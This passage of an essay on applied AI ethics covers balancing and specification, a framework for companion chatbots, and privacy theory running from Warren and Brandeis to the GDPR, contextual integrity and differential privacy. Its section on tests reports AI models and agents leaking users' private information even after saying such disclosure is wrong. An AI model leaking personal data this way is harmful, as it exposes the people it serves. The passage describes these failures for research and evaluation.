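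This is a good reply, but balancing still relies partly on intuition. Reasons can show that loneliness and dependence both matter to the widower, but not how much weight to give each. An operator with a million users also can't deliberate afresh every evening, so it has to write its conclusion down. Defenders of balancing allow this if the resulting rule of thumb makes clear which values people weighed to reach it. Careful balancing and careful specification then differ mainly in whether the rule comes with its reasons.

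*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) objects that both methods appeal to what is good or bad for human beings, and that principlism has no theory of this. The objection fits the chatbot well. To say how much the widower would lose by confiding in software instead of friends, the operator needs some view of how good an evening with a chatbot is compared with an evening in company, and the principles of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice don't supply one.

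### Comparing cases

Casuists, such as Toulmin, start from cases that people have already settled. The ethicist Carson Strong set out a procedure, which *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* describes in order to criticise it. Someone following the procedure lists the values at stake and the available actions, then works out the morally relevant ways in which such cases can differ. For each action, they find a clear case in which that action is justified. They then decide which of these clear cases most resembles their own.

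Strong applied this to a baby with trisomy 18, a severe chromosomal disorder, whose oesophagus did not reach her stomach. She also had serious heart defects. She had a 10 per cent chance of surviving her first year, and would have severe mental deficits if she did. Her parents wanted no surgery and no artificial feeding. Strong compared her case with two clear ones, both involving babies with the same oesophageal defect. The first baby also had Klinefelter's syndrome, which would leave him with fairly mild problems and an IQ 10 to 15 points lower than otherwise. Doctors should treat him even if his parents object. The second was born without most of the brain, and doctors may follow the parents' wish to stop treatment. Strong judged the girl's case closer to the second.

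His critics reply that the comparison did no work. Strong argued from the girl's poor chance of survival and her likely lack of awareness, and those facts support his verdict whether or not anybody mentions another baby. Beauchamp makes a similar point about casuistry in general. Nobody can call two cases alike without some norm that picks out the features that matter, and the comparison itself doesn't provide that norm. If the first cases in a series reflect a prejudice, later ones may inherit it. (*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* adds that a judge's precedent binds even after a five-to-four vote, whereas a moral verdict that narrow persuades hardly anyone.)

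*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* defends specification against Strong by arguing that his own method, casuistry, has much the same structure and function. It also argues that applied ethics needs some method of this kind to identify the morally relevant facts.

Comparing cases can still reveal a neglected fact. A care worker who calls a resident "darling" because the resident enjoys it does nothing wrong. A telephone service that charges by the minute and tells its staff to call lonely customers "darling" seems to be exploiting them. With these two cases in mind, we can ask whether the chatbot's operator earns more when the widower talks for longer, a question that neither "respect autonomy" nor "do no harm" would have raised so directly.

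People who use reflective equilibrium begin with the judgements they trust most, about single cases or broad principles, and draft principles to fit them. They test the draft on further cases, revise whatever fits badly, and repeat. Beauchamp's example is the allocation of donated organs. Giving them to the patients who will live longest produces the most benefit, and giving them to those who have waited longest gives everybody an equal chance. A hospital that wants to use both ideas has to limit each, and then check the result against other commitments, such as not discriminating against the elderly.

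Making beliefs coherent doesn't guarantee that they are true, since a group can start from bad judgements and make them fit together perfectly. Beauchamp notes that the Hippocratic tradition, the starting point for medical ethics for centuries, turned out to be a generally unreliable basis. The process also has no natural end, so a team with a deadline has to stop somewhere and treat what it has as provisional.

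### A rule for companion chatbots

Philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai and AI researchers from industry and academia have extended specification to a chatbot's replies. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first rejects two simpler kinds of rule.

One possible rule is uniform restriction, under which a chatbot refuses all users on risky subjects or drops warm language from every reply. Xu and colleagues object that companion chatbots help some isolated people, and have in documented cases eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. They also think restriction targets the wrong thing, because a user's false belief or dependence builds up over many exchanges, each of which may look harmless. A chatbot that answers "I understand, and I am here" and one that answers "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can do the same harm if both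 are available without limit. People whom a restricted chatbot turns away may also move to models that nobody supervises, though this is only a plausible guess, since the paper gives no figures for it.

The other rule restricts what a chatbot may do with listed groups, such as minors, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses. No such list is complete. Xu and colleagues imagine a user who is 78, lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and who could easily be the widower. If the operator applies the strictest rule that fits him, he faces the most restrictions because he has the most troubles. If it applies whichever rule matches first, his protection is arbitrary. Vulnerability also changes, for example after a divorce or a diagnosis, but a label tends to stick and to stigmatise, and users learn what not to disclose.

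The paper proposes assessing situations instead of people. A vulnerability situation combines the user's condition, what the conversation is about, where the relationship is heading, and the technical and commercial setting, such as whether the chatbot is always available. The paper describes five such situations, which often overlap.

| Situation | How a sympathetic chatbot can do harm | Some requirements on its replies |
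| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Soothing talk delays help in an emergency | In acute danger, interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and say where to get help |
| Emotional | Small errors of tone make distress worse | Acknowledge the feeling before advising; do not reassure without limit |
| Cognitive | The user takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence for a false belief | Prefer accuracy to agreement; separate feelings from facts |
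| Autonomy | Decisions pass from the user to the chatbot, or it steers them unnoticed | Make alternatives visible; support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | The chatbot displaces other people | No endearments or claims to exclusivity; do not penalise the user for leaving |

Group membership still has a smaller role, as a reason to start with more protection. The paper treats this as indispensable for minors. A child may learn what to expect of a relationship from thousands of ordinary conversations, none of which would show a sign of trouble on its own.

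Xu and colleagues specify seven principles for these situations: Beauchamp and Childress's four, plus respect, the promotion of interpersonal connectedness, and special protection for certain groups. Explicability is not among them. Connectedness requires a chatbot to strengthen a user's relationships with other people, not replace them. For the relational situation, Xu and colleagues add the details that Richardson asked for. When a user shows signs of growing attachment, such as becoming distressed when the chatbot is unavailable or mentioning other people less, the chatbot should intervene early and gently. It should keep a calm tone, avoid endearments (such as calling the widower "darling"), and occasionally point the user towards other people.

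The system has to detect cues, identify the situations present, weigh the principles, adjust its reply, escalate severe cases and reassess as things change. Four safeguards limit this process. The system should infer no more than the reply requires. For example, it can avoid endorsing a persecutory belief without deciding that the user has psychosis. Its assessments should expire, and users must be able to dispute them. It should also try the least intrusive, most easily reversed measure first.

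The ban on endearments fits this scheme awkwardly. The authors describe relational vulnerability as "close to universal among sustained users", so the ban would cover nearly everyone who uses a companion chatbot regularly. That makes it almost a uniform restriction on wording, the kind of rule they had argued misses the harm. Autonomy is also missing from their list of the main principles for the relational situation, which includes connectedness, non-maleficence and respect. Somebody has already weighed the widower's wishes against his dependence, and the requirement does not record how, which is what the defenders of balancing complain about. He could use his right to dispute the assessment, but the paper doesn't explain what effect his objection should have.

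The scheme is also difficult to apply in practice, because attachment shows only across many conversations and the system is not allowed to keep a lasting classification of the user. It could perhaps keep the conversations and reassess them each time, but the user would have somewhat less privacy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements exceed what current systems can reliably do, and they present no test of the scheme.

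### Procedures for organisations

A group of researchers wrote those requirements, but an organisation that builds or buys AI has to decide which of its own people, if any, should turn principles into requirements. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, use defence as their example and propose giving this work to an independent ethics board. They worry that developers would choose whichever reading of a principle suited them. They also object to "ethics devolution", in which an institution leaves its employees to settle moral questions without the expertise or resources to do so. The board would include experts on AI, military ethics and law, and representatives of the defence institution, technology providers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. Its members would try to agree on norms that everybody affected could accept as fair.

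The board begins by deciding how finely to divide a system's life into stages. It will overlook risks if the stages are too broad, and the guidelines become unmanageable if they are too narrow. Taddeo and colleagues suggest six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For each stage, they name the accountable parties and the likely ethical risks.

Next the board interprets each principle by its purpose, as some judges interpret constitutions and treaties. It asks what values the principle protects and what someone must do at each stage to protect them in practice. Taddeo and colleagues illustrate this with the UK Ministry of Defence's principle of human-centricity, under which the ministry must consider the effects of AI on people and treat them with respect, including the targets of military action. Before a project could leave procurement, it might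 need:

- an analysis of its ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them;
- a cost-benefit analysis showing that the system has military or organisational value and that any breach of rights would be proportionate;
- evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives;
- evidence that the supplier is open about its work and keeps traceable records.

Finally, when principles conflict, the board states the conditions under which one takes precedence. It can do this by setting a tolerance for each requirement. For example, if a supplier can't show how it built a system, it may be impossible to tell who is responsible for a failure. This applies to both a system that manages supplies and one used in an attack, but the consequences are far worse in an attack, so the board should be much less tolerant there.

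Taddeo and colleagues stress that their requirements are hypothetical, since no such board produced them. The requirements give more detail about which documents a project needs than about what would make it acceptable. Whoever writes the cost-benefit analysis still has to answer the hard question of when a breach of someone's rights is proportionate. The board's independence would depend on who appoints and pays its members. The paper discloses that the Ministry of Defence funded the research and that Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board.

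Ethicists of technology have developed another procedure, called value-sensitive design or design for values, which builds ethical requirements into the product. Designers first identify the values at stake, partly by asking everyone whom the system will affect. They turn each value into norms, and each norm into requirements that someone can build and check. A New Zealand insurer's claims system illustrates these steps, though its designers may not have reasoned this way. The value is accountability, and one norm under it is that nobody should have a claim rejected without a clear reason and a person who answers for the decision. The design requirement is that the program may approve claims but never reject them. The company pays approved claims automatically, and almost 95 per cent of claimants get their money nearly at once. Staff fully review every possible rejection.

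This works because fraudulent claims are rare and an occasional wrong payment costs less than checking every claim by hand. In a hospital the same design could do harm, since a program that gave out diagnoses automatically and referred only the people it judged healthy to a doctor would frighten many people for nothing. Medicine therefore needs a different requirement from insurance, even if the same norm applies to both.

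When requirements conflict, designers can choose the best overall compromise, settle for a design good enough on every value, rewrite the requirements so that they no longer conflict, or look for a technical invention that satisfies them all. They also have to keep checking the system after release. In 2014 Uber's pricing program raised fares as people tried to leave the scene of an attack, because it responded to demand whatever the cause. Uber responded by setting up a control room where a person could switch the program off. Asking the people affected helps designers notice such problems sooner, but it can't settle what is right, because people may accept a system that they have good reason to reject, and someone still has to judge their reasons.

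### The uncodifiability thesis

Uber's designers could have added an exception for attacks, and then perhaps one for floods. Some philosophers think the list of exceptions would never end. According to the uncodifiability thesis, which Furlan defends, no finite set of rules can capture how the moral features of acts depend on ordinary facts.

The holism of reasons supports the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes this holism as the view that a fact can favour an act in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against an intrusive law. Similarly, the word "darling" may comfort one widower and keep another from his friends.

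Anyone who favours specification will want to write exceptions into the principle. For example, people should keep their promises unless they promised something immoral or were forced to promise, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this list has no obvious end. Furlan argues that the possible combinations of facts may be infinite, in which case no finite rule could cover them all. Even if a complete rulebook were possible, he thinks it would resemble the United States tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and each conflict between rules would require another rule. He would rather cultivate people's judgement.

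Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn words like "right" from examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could not do unless right acts had some pattern in common. Furlan accepts that there is a pattern but denies that anyone can reduce it to a formula, any more than a formula could produce beautiful music. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that the thesis shows only how limited human rule-writers are, but a company that employs them would still face those limits.

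Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp give a more useful answer. They argue that all principles are somewhat indeterminate, so people who believe in principles can accept the uncodifiability thesis and rely on judgement to apply them. An operator, in any case, needs only a rule about endearments that works tolerably well for one product, not a code for the whole of morality.

But this answer assumes that somebody with good judgement is applying the rule. A doctor can notice that an advance directive doesn't fit the patient in front of her, but when the widower makes his request late at night, no member of staff is in the conversation. The chatbot may handle it well. For the times when it doesn't, the operator could let users appeal to a named employee who may make exceptions to the rule on endearments and must record the reason for each. After a few months the operator would have a file of settled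 cases to consult when it revises the rule.

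## What happens to a right to privacy on its way to a rule for an AI system?

A chatbot operator that keeps a file of exceptions to its rule on endearments creates a new privacy problem, because each entry records why a lonely person wanted to hear a pet name. Privacy has a longer history of practical rules than most principles in AI ethics. Two lawyers argued for the right in 1890, a US government committee drafted rules for computer records in 1973, and the European Union gave similar rules the force of law in 2016. Computer scientists now test whether AI assistants share appropriate information with each person.

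### What the right protects

In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890) asked what American law could do about newspaper gossip and cameras that could now photograph people without their cooperation. Judges already stopped people from publishing other people's letters, and usually explained this as protecting property. Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed. Suppose a husband's diary mentions that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. Nobody may publish this, yet copyright would not stop anyone from reporting the fact in other words. They argued that the law must therefore be protecting the fact itself, as part of a general right "to be let alone".

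Warren and Brandeis did not think anyone could reduce the right to privacy to a formula. A newspaper that reports a private person's speech impediment wrongs him, but the same report about a candidate for Congress may be legitimate. The right ends when a person publishes the facts or agrees to their publication, though a letter sent to a few people for a limited purpose doesn't count as published. A publisher cannot defend itself by showing that the facts are true.

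Warren and Brandeis also wrote that people may ordinarily decide how far others learn their thoughts and feelings, and many later writers treated this as central to privacy. The most cited version is in Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defines privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them (discussed in Austin, *Re-Reading Westin*, 2019). *The right to privacy unveiled* reports that most theorists believe in a moral right to privacy but disagree about its nature. Among those who think it is a right of its own, the paper reports, perhaps the most popular view is that it is a right of control.

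The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that privacy is not a distinct right. Under what she called the simplifying hypothesis, set out in Pomona College's course notes, everything that people call a right to privacy already belongs to some other right, usually one over their property or person. Someone who uses an X-ray device to look into a house violates the owner's right not to be looked at, a right the owner would have waived by walking down the street. On this view, privacy is only a name for some of these rights and doesn't explain why anyone has them.

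Thomson saw that gossip might cause trouble for her hypothesis. Suppose your acquaintances share very personal facts about you, but nobody spied to get them and nobody is breaking a confidence. Thomson could find no right outside the privacy cluster that this would violate. She answered that people "simply do not have rights against others that they shall not gossip about us" (quoted in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*). Many philosophers disagree with her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* calls the arguments against her strong.

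### Disputes that a rule-writer can leave open

Someone writing rules for the therapy chatbot doesn't need to know whether privacy is one right or several. Staff who open conversations out of curiosity do wrong whether privacy is a right of its own or users only have a right not to have strangers listen to them. Two managers could therefore agree to forbid it even if they never agree on which right it violates.

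Gossip is a harder case for Thomson's account. Suppose the operator has stored the conversations lawfully and promised nothing about them, and it sells an insurer a list of users who mention panic attacks. Nobody has spied or broken a promise, so it is hard to say which right Thomson would think the operator had violated. If privacy is control over information about oneself, the wrong is obvious. A rule-writer therefore has to decide whether the rules cover only how people get information or also what they do with it.

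She also has to decide how much a user's consent can justify. If privacy is control, a user who ticks a box has exercised that control. Austin rereads Westin to argue that the law should instead secure meaningful choices, because people can choose only among the kinds of privacy that existing systems and social practices make available. A user can consent and still have had a poor choice, such as letting staff read everything or doing without the chatbot.

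The ethicist Cansu Canca considers what an operator may trade privacy for. In *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (2020), she separates core principles, which concern things valuable for their own sake, from instrumental principles, which protect those things. Her core principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence (in which she includes avoiding harm) and justice. Privacy, consent and transparency are instrumental. A team may replace one instrumental principle with another if the replacement protects the core principles just as well, and Canca sees no deep dilemma in doing so. For example, judges who use a program to set bail need to understand its reasoning, but drivers don't need an explanation of how a program saves fuel.

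This view can answer the feminist criticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Catharine MacKinnon, that men have used privacy to shield abuse at home. If privacy matters because it protects autonomy, it has little claim where it protects one person's power over another. But overriding an instrumental principle can still be hard to justify. In Canca's own example, scientists need personal data quickly to build a system that diagnoses a contagious disease, and they can't fully anonymise the data. In her view, disregarding privacy here would violate autonomy, so the team faces a real dilemma and should call in an ethicist. The chatbot operator would face much the same dilemma if it wanted to read conversations secretly to prevent suicides. Treating privacy as instrumental leads the team to look for a substitute, but there may not be one.

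### From five rules to a regulation

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on computerised records about people. One member was Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to the report, most members probably began without much sense of urgency but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. They concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems.

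The committee considered simply recommending a legal right to privacy. It decided, in the chapter *Safeguards for Privacy*, that such a right would do little without a precise definition, and that the best-known definitions gave the person in the record too much say. A hospital and its patient both need the patient's file, so neither should control it alone. The committee called this mutuality, and it proposed procedures through which both sides could take part. These rested on five principles of fair information practice:

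- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- Organisations must make sure that data are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

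An auditor can check most of this without a theory of privacy. But, as the committee acknowledged, its approach could not determine in advance which data anyone should record. The chatbot operator could announce its archive, let users inspect and correct their conversations, and still store every word. The committee wanted a law covering all automated systems that held personal data, with criminal penalties. Congress confined the Privacy Act of 1974 to federal agencies, and the United States has since added separate laws for particular kinds of records, such as school and video rental records.

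European countries were meanwhile passing broader laws that differed from one another, and companies feared the differences would stop data from crossing borders. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, asked a group of experts led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby to find common ground. The resulting *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) has eight principles, which cover limits on collection, data quality, stating purposes, limits on use, security, openness, individuals' rights over their data, and accountability.

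This list went beyond the American five in three ways. Organisations had to limit what they collected. They had to state their purpose no later than the time of collection, which gave people something definite to compare later uses with. And one party, the "data controller", had to answer for compliance. The guidelines covered paper files as well as computerised ones. Unlike the American proposal, they also aimed to keep data moving, so member countries were supposed to avoid privacy laws that obstructed this more than necessary. The guidelines were not binding, but according to *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022), they became the foundation of most national data protection laws. When the OECD (2013) revised them, it kept all eight principles and added practical duties, such as telling the authorities about serious security breaches.

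Kirby's experts left some questions open because they could not agree. They disagreed about how long organisations should keep data, for example, and doubted that any set of data was sensitive everywhere. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, settled how long data may be kept, at least formally. As adopted, its Article 5 requires organisations to keep data in identifiable form no longer than their purposes require, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. They may hold only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", a stricter test than the relevance the OECD had asked for. They must also be able to show that they comply.

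In *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, Helbing identifies transparency, security and accountability as the GDPR's additions to the EU's 1995 directive, though security and accountability had been on the OECD's list since 1980. Other articles of the GDPR, listed by Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, give people the right to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere, and deal with automated decisions about individuals. The largest change from the OECD's guidelines, under which nobody could be fined, was legal force. Regulators can fine companies that break the GDPR.

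Applying the legal terms still raises moral questions. Whether it is "necessary" for the operator to store every conversation to find users at risk of suicide depends on whether a less intrusive method would work and how many missed cases would be tolerable. The regulation's preamble, like Westin, says that people should have control of their own data, but it adds that data protection is "not an absolute right" and must be balanced against other rights. A lawyer applying the GDPR to the chatbot therefore has to do some of the same balancing as an ethicist, though she has case law to help her and a court may overrule her.

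### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy helps more with the question of who may tell whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from the trouble older theories had explaining what was wrong with surveillance in public places. People in a street let passers-by see them, but it doesn't follow that a company may combine a month of street-camera recordings and send an employer a list of the places a worker visited.

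According to contextual integrity, privacy is neither secrecy nor control. It is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate if it fits the legitimate norms of the social setting that the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but which would be out of place with a bank's loan officer. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which calls contextual integrity the de facto standard for such questions in research on language models, lists the five parameters that describe a flow:

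- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or under a court order.

Changing any one of these can change the verdict. A doctor may send a test result to a specialist in confidence, for example, but not to the patient's brother. The list works rather like Richardson's specification, except that it sets in advance which kinds of detail to fill in.

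### Booking an appointment

Suppose a forklift driver asks an AI assistant to book a doctor's appointment about a tremor in her hand. The assistant can read her email, calendar and past conversations with it, which show that she takes medicine for anxiety, that her mother has Parkinson's disease and that she has quarrelled with her manager.

For the message to the clinic, the assistant is the sender (acting for the patient), the booking desk is the recipient, the patient is the subject, a symptom is the type of information, and the transmission principle is confidence for the purpose of arranging care. That flow is ordinary. The other messages need separate answers, which might look like this:

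| Recipient | What to pass on | On what terms | What to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic's booking desk | Name, contact details, "hand tremor for six weeks" | In confidence, to arrange care | The quarrel, the mother's illness |
| Doctor | Her medicine and her mother's illness, once she confirms | In confidence, for diagnosis | The quarrel, unless she thinks stress matters |
| Employer | "Away on Thursday from 2 to 4" | As the firm's rules on absence require | The symptom and the clinic's name |
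| Calendar | Full details, in an entry that only she can open | Colleagues see "busy" | Any title that reveals the reason |

The mother's illness is hard for the control theory to explain. The information is about her and she has not agreed to share it, so her daughter seems to be disclosing something that is not hers to share. Yet doctors routinely ask about family history, and hardly anyone thinks a patient wrongs her mother by answering. Contextual integrity explains this easily, because medical norms permit a patient to tell her doctor about a parent's illness. They would not permit the assistant to tell the daughter's employer about it.

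A careless assistant would probably disclose too much through the calendar, because it doesn't look like a recipient. If colleagues can see it, the employer can learn from an entry called "Neurology, 2 pm" what the message about Thursday left out. Users also tend to forget that the company providing the assistant is a recipient, since every fact passes through its computers. The EU's GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as keeping an address book, so the patient can organise her own life as she likes. It still covers companies that provide the means for those activities, so the assistant's provider has duties about the data it keeps.

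In one respect the theory gives less help than the table suggests. She drives a forklift, and a tremor might endanger her colleagues. Some employers have a doctor who may tell the firm whether a worker is fit to drive without passing on the diagnosis, which changes both the recipient and the type of information. In a firm without one, the norms of medicine and those of workplace safety may conflict, and the five parameters describe the conflict without resolving it. The assistant should at least not resolve it alone by writing to the manager. (Doctors have professional duties of confidentiality that the assistant's provider may not share.)

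### Tests of AI assistants

Researchers have turned contextual integrity into tests. One of the best known is PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024. They ask a model whether a disclosure would be acceptable, then have it act as an agent in the same situation, with access to private material and a message to write. Models often gave the right answer and leaked the information anyway. GPT-4 leaked information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, in about 39 per cent, even when the instructions asked for care with privacy. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes the result as a gap between models' answers about privacy norms and their behaviour when carrying out a user's request. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes a later test, Privacy in Action, as studying the same gap in more realistic workflows.

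Questioning an assistant may not show how it will act. The assistant may correctly answer that the forklift driver's employer shouldn't learn about her tremor, and still mention the tremor when she asks for a helpful explanation of her absence.

Assistants with a long memory have further opportunities to leak personal information. In 2025 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues built a test called CIMemories, with invented users who each had more than 100 attributes. Every attribute was necessary for some tasks and out of place in others, so a model could not score well by staying silent. Models shared up to 69 per cent of the attributes in tasks where they did not belong. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the figure rose from 0.1 per cent with one task to 9.6 per cent over 40, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Telling models to take care with privacy did not solve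 the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

Small leak rates also add up in ordinary use. If an assistant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak on each task, independent of other tasks, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 tasks. Somebody who lets it handle her email may give it 100 tasks in a week.

GPT-5 is now several generations old, and its scores are weak evidence of how often current models leak information, but the problem has not gone away. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) demonstrates a failure by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. Someone in a personnel department asked the agent to send an update about a job candidate, using material from Gmail and Google Docs, and it disclosed sensitive information that the update didn't need. One demonstration doesn't establish a rate, but it does show a recent and very capable model making the kind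 of mistake that the 2024 tests were checking for, in a task that offices perform every day.

Newer tests cover more of the situations in which agents work. *Capable but Careless* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer across several applications, where they may move a fact from a spreadsheet to a chat window in a few clicks. *Loose Lips* extends CIMemories to dialogue between agents, and varies the prompt, the model family and the number of turns. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents in a shared community became more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. The paper concludes that testing one model on one instruction at a time misses part of the risk.

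That last finding also exposes a difficulty in the theory. If norms are just what members of a group do and expect, an agent that copies its talkative neighbours is following the norms. Nissenbaum's theory avoids this by requiring *legitimate* norms, which serve the values and purposes of the setting, such as health in medicine. But somebody has to judge legitimacy, and in a new setting there may be no agreed purpose to judge by. The operator of a therapy chatbot, for example, faces Moor's conceptual vacuum again, because there are no established norms of therapy by chatbot to look up.

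Test designers face the same problem when they mark the answers. Some take their norms from the GDPR or from American statutes on health data and children's data, as *MPCI-Bench* explains. Others have asked the public. Neither method shows that a norm is good, and a law may permit a disclosure that patients would hate.

Automated scoring adds its own errors. *PrivacyFlow* criticises AgentDAM, a 2025 test of agents that use websites, for counting any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. That rule would penalise the assistant for telling the clinic about the forklift driver's tremor. *PrivacyAlign* objects to tests that search for a predefined list of words or attributes. Such a search might miss "Neurology, 2 pm" because it contains no forbidden word. *PrivacyAlign* instead uses human annotations, which are slower to collect and can disagree with one another.

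### Differential privacy

Some uses of data require no facts about any particular person. The therapy chatbot's operator may want to know what share of its users have thought about suicide in the past month, to decide how many crisis counsellors to pay for. It could estimate that share without learning any user's answer for certain, using randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965.

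In the version with coins, each user flips one in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully, and if it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A user whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4, so the likelihood ratio is 3. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she had considered suicide should raise this to 25 per cent after seeing her "yes".

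The operator can still estimate the share *p* of all users who would truthfully say yes, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 300 of 1,000 users say yes, then 0.3 = 1/4 + *p*/2, which gives an estimate of 10 per cent for *p*.

Differential privacy makes this kind of protection general. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

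P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. For the coin survey that factor is 3, so ε (epsilon) is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection. AI developers can get a similar guarantee for a whole model, usually with a small allowance for failure, by limiting how far any one person's data can shift it during training and adding random noise. This addresses what *PrivacyFlow* describes as the traditional worry about language models, that they memorise personal details from their training data and later expose them.

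The mathematics shows what each ε costs but not which to choose. The operator could change the coins so that users give the true answer more or less often. With 1,000 users, of whom 10 per cent would truthfully say yes, the options include these:

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Suspicion of 10% rises, after a "yes", to | Typical error in the estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 32 percentage points |
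| 1.1 | 75% | 25% | 3 percentage points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 1 percentage point |

At an ε of 0.1 the survey is useless for hiring counsellors, and at 5 it gives users almost no protection. Between these values, a lower ε better protects everyone who answers, while a higher one benefits people in crisis, who need enough counsellors on duty. The two groups only partly overlap, and someone has to balance their interests by deciding how much exposure the first should accept for the sake of the second. That decision sets ε, and it can't be derived from a theorem.

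The operator must also decide whether ε limits one survey or all the surveys a user ever answers. If it repeats the survey every month with fresh coins and the truth stays the same, the ratios multiply, and after ten months a user's answers could support a likelihood ratio of 3^10, or 59,049. Another choice is whether "one person's data" means one conversation or all of a user's conversations. The US Census Bureau faced such choices with the 2020 census. After data users asked for more accuracy, it settled on a total ε of 19.61 for the figures used to draw voting districts. In the worst case, that would allow a likelihood ratio of more than 300 million, although the typical risk is far lower.

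Differential privacy also doesn't prevent some harms. Suppose the operator publishes a differentially private study which finds that people who write to the chatbot after three in the morning are often depressed. An insurer could use this finding to raise the price for a night-shift nurse who never took part. The study didn't expose her data, since its result didn't depend on her, but information about her sleep now flows into a decision where it arguably doesn't belong. And differential privacy is no use for booking an appointment, because the clinic needs accurate symptoms and the method would randomly alter them.

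### What each step gained and lost

| Step | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a right to be let alone to the rules of 1973 | Duties that an outsider can check | An answer to whether a record should exist at all |
| To the OECD guidelines | Limits on collection, and terms that many countries could accept | Penalties, and an undivided concern with the person in the record |
| To the GDPR | Legal force, and a test of necessity | Some plainness: people must ask a lawyer what "necessary" means |
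| To contextual integrity | Attention to who tells whom, and on what terms | A fixed text to consult when the setting is new |
| To a test for AI agents | Rates that developers can compare | Cases on which the people who mark the answers disagree |
| To differential privacy | A proof | Any concern with how people use the published results |

A team can recover some of what is lost by using several of these approaches at once. The operator could apply the GDPR to its archive, contextual integrity to its staff's access and differential privacy to its surveys. But an engineer who is told only to keep ε below 1 and the leak rate below 2 per cent can meet both targets without asking whether the company should be storing the conversations. Somebody has to raise that question with her manager before she builds the database.

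## Why do people who share a principle end up with conflicting rules?

An engineer and her manager can both believe in privacy and still disagree about whether their company should store its users' conversations. Companies, governments and charities have published hundreds of documents on AI ethics, most of them since 2016. Their lists of principles are similar, but people who start from those lists often write conflicting rules. These conflicts can come from vague wording or different priorities. Rules about fairness can also conflict because some mathematical definitions of fairness usually cannot be met at the same time.

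### What surveys of AI principles count

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 AI ethics documents and sorted their contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Only six documents mentioned solidarity.

In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 documents and 17 groups of principles. Much the same principles were the most common, along with reliability and safety, which 78 per cent of the documents cited. Governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability, and civil-society groups for fairness.

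These counts probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers had to decide which words expressed the same principle. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice and fairness if it raised any of about sixteen ideas, including consistency, diversity, equality and redress. A company's promise to treat all customers consistently and a campaign's demand for redress for past discrimination would therefore both count as support for the same principle. The researchers themselves reported that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. On responsibility, for example, some documents held developers accountable while others held whole industries accountable, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

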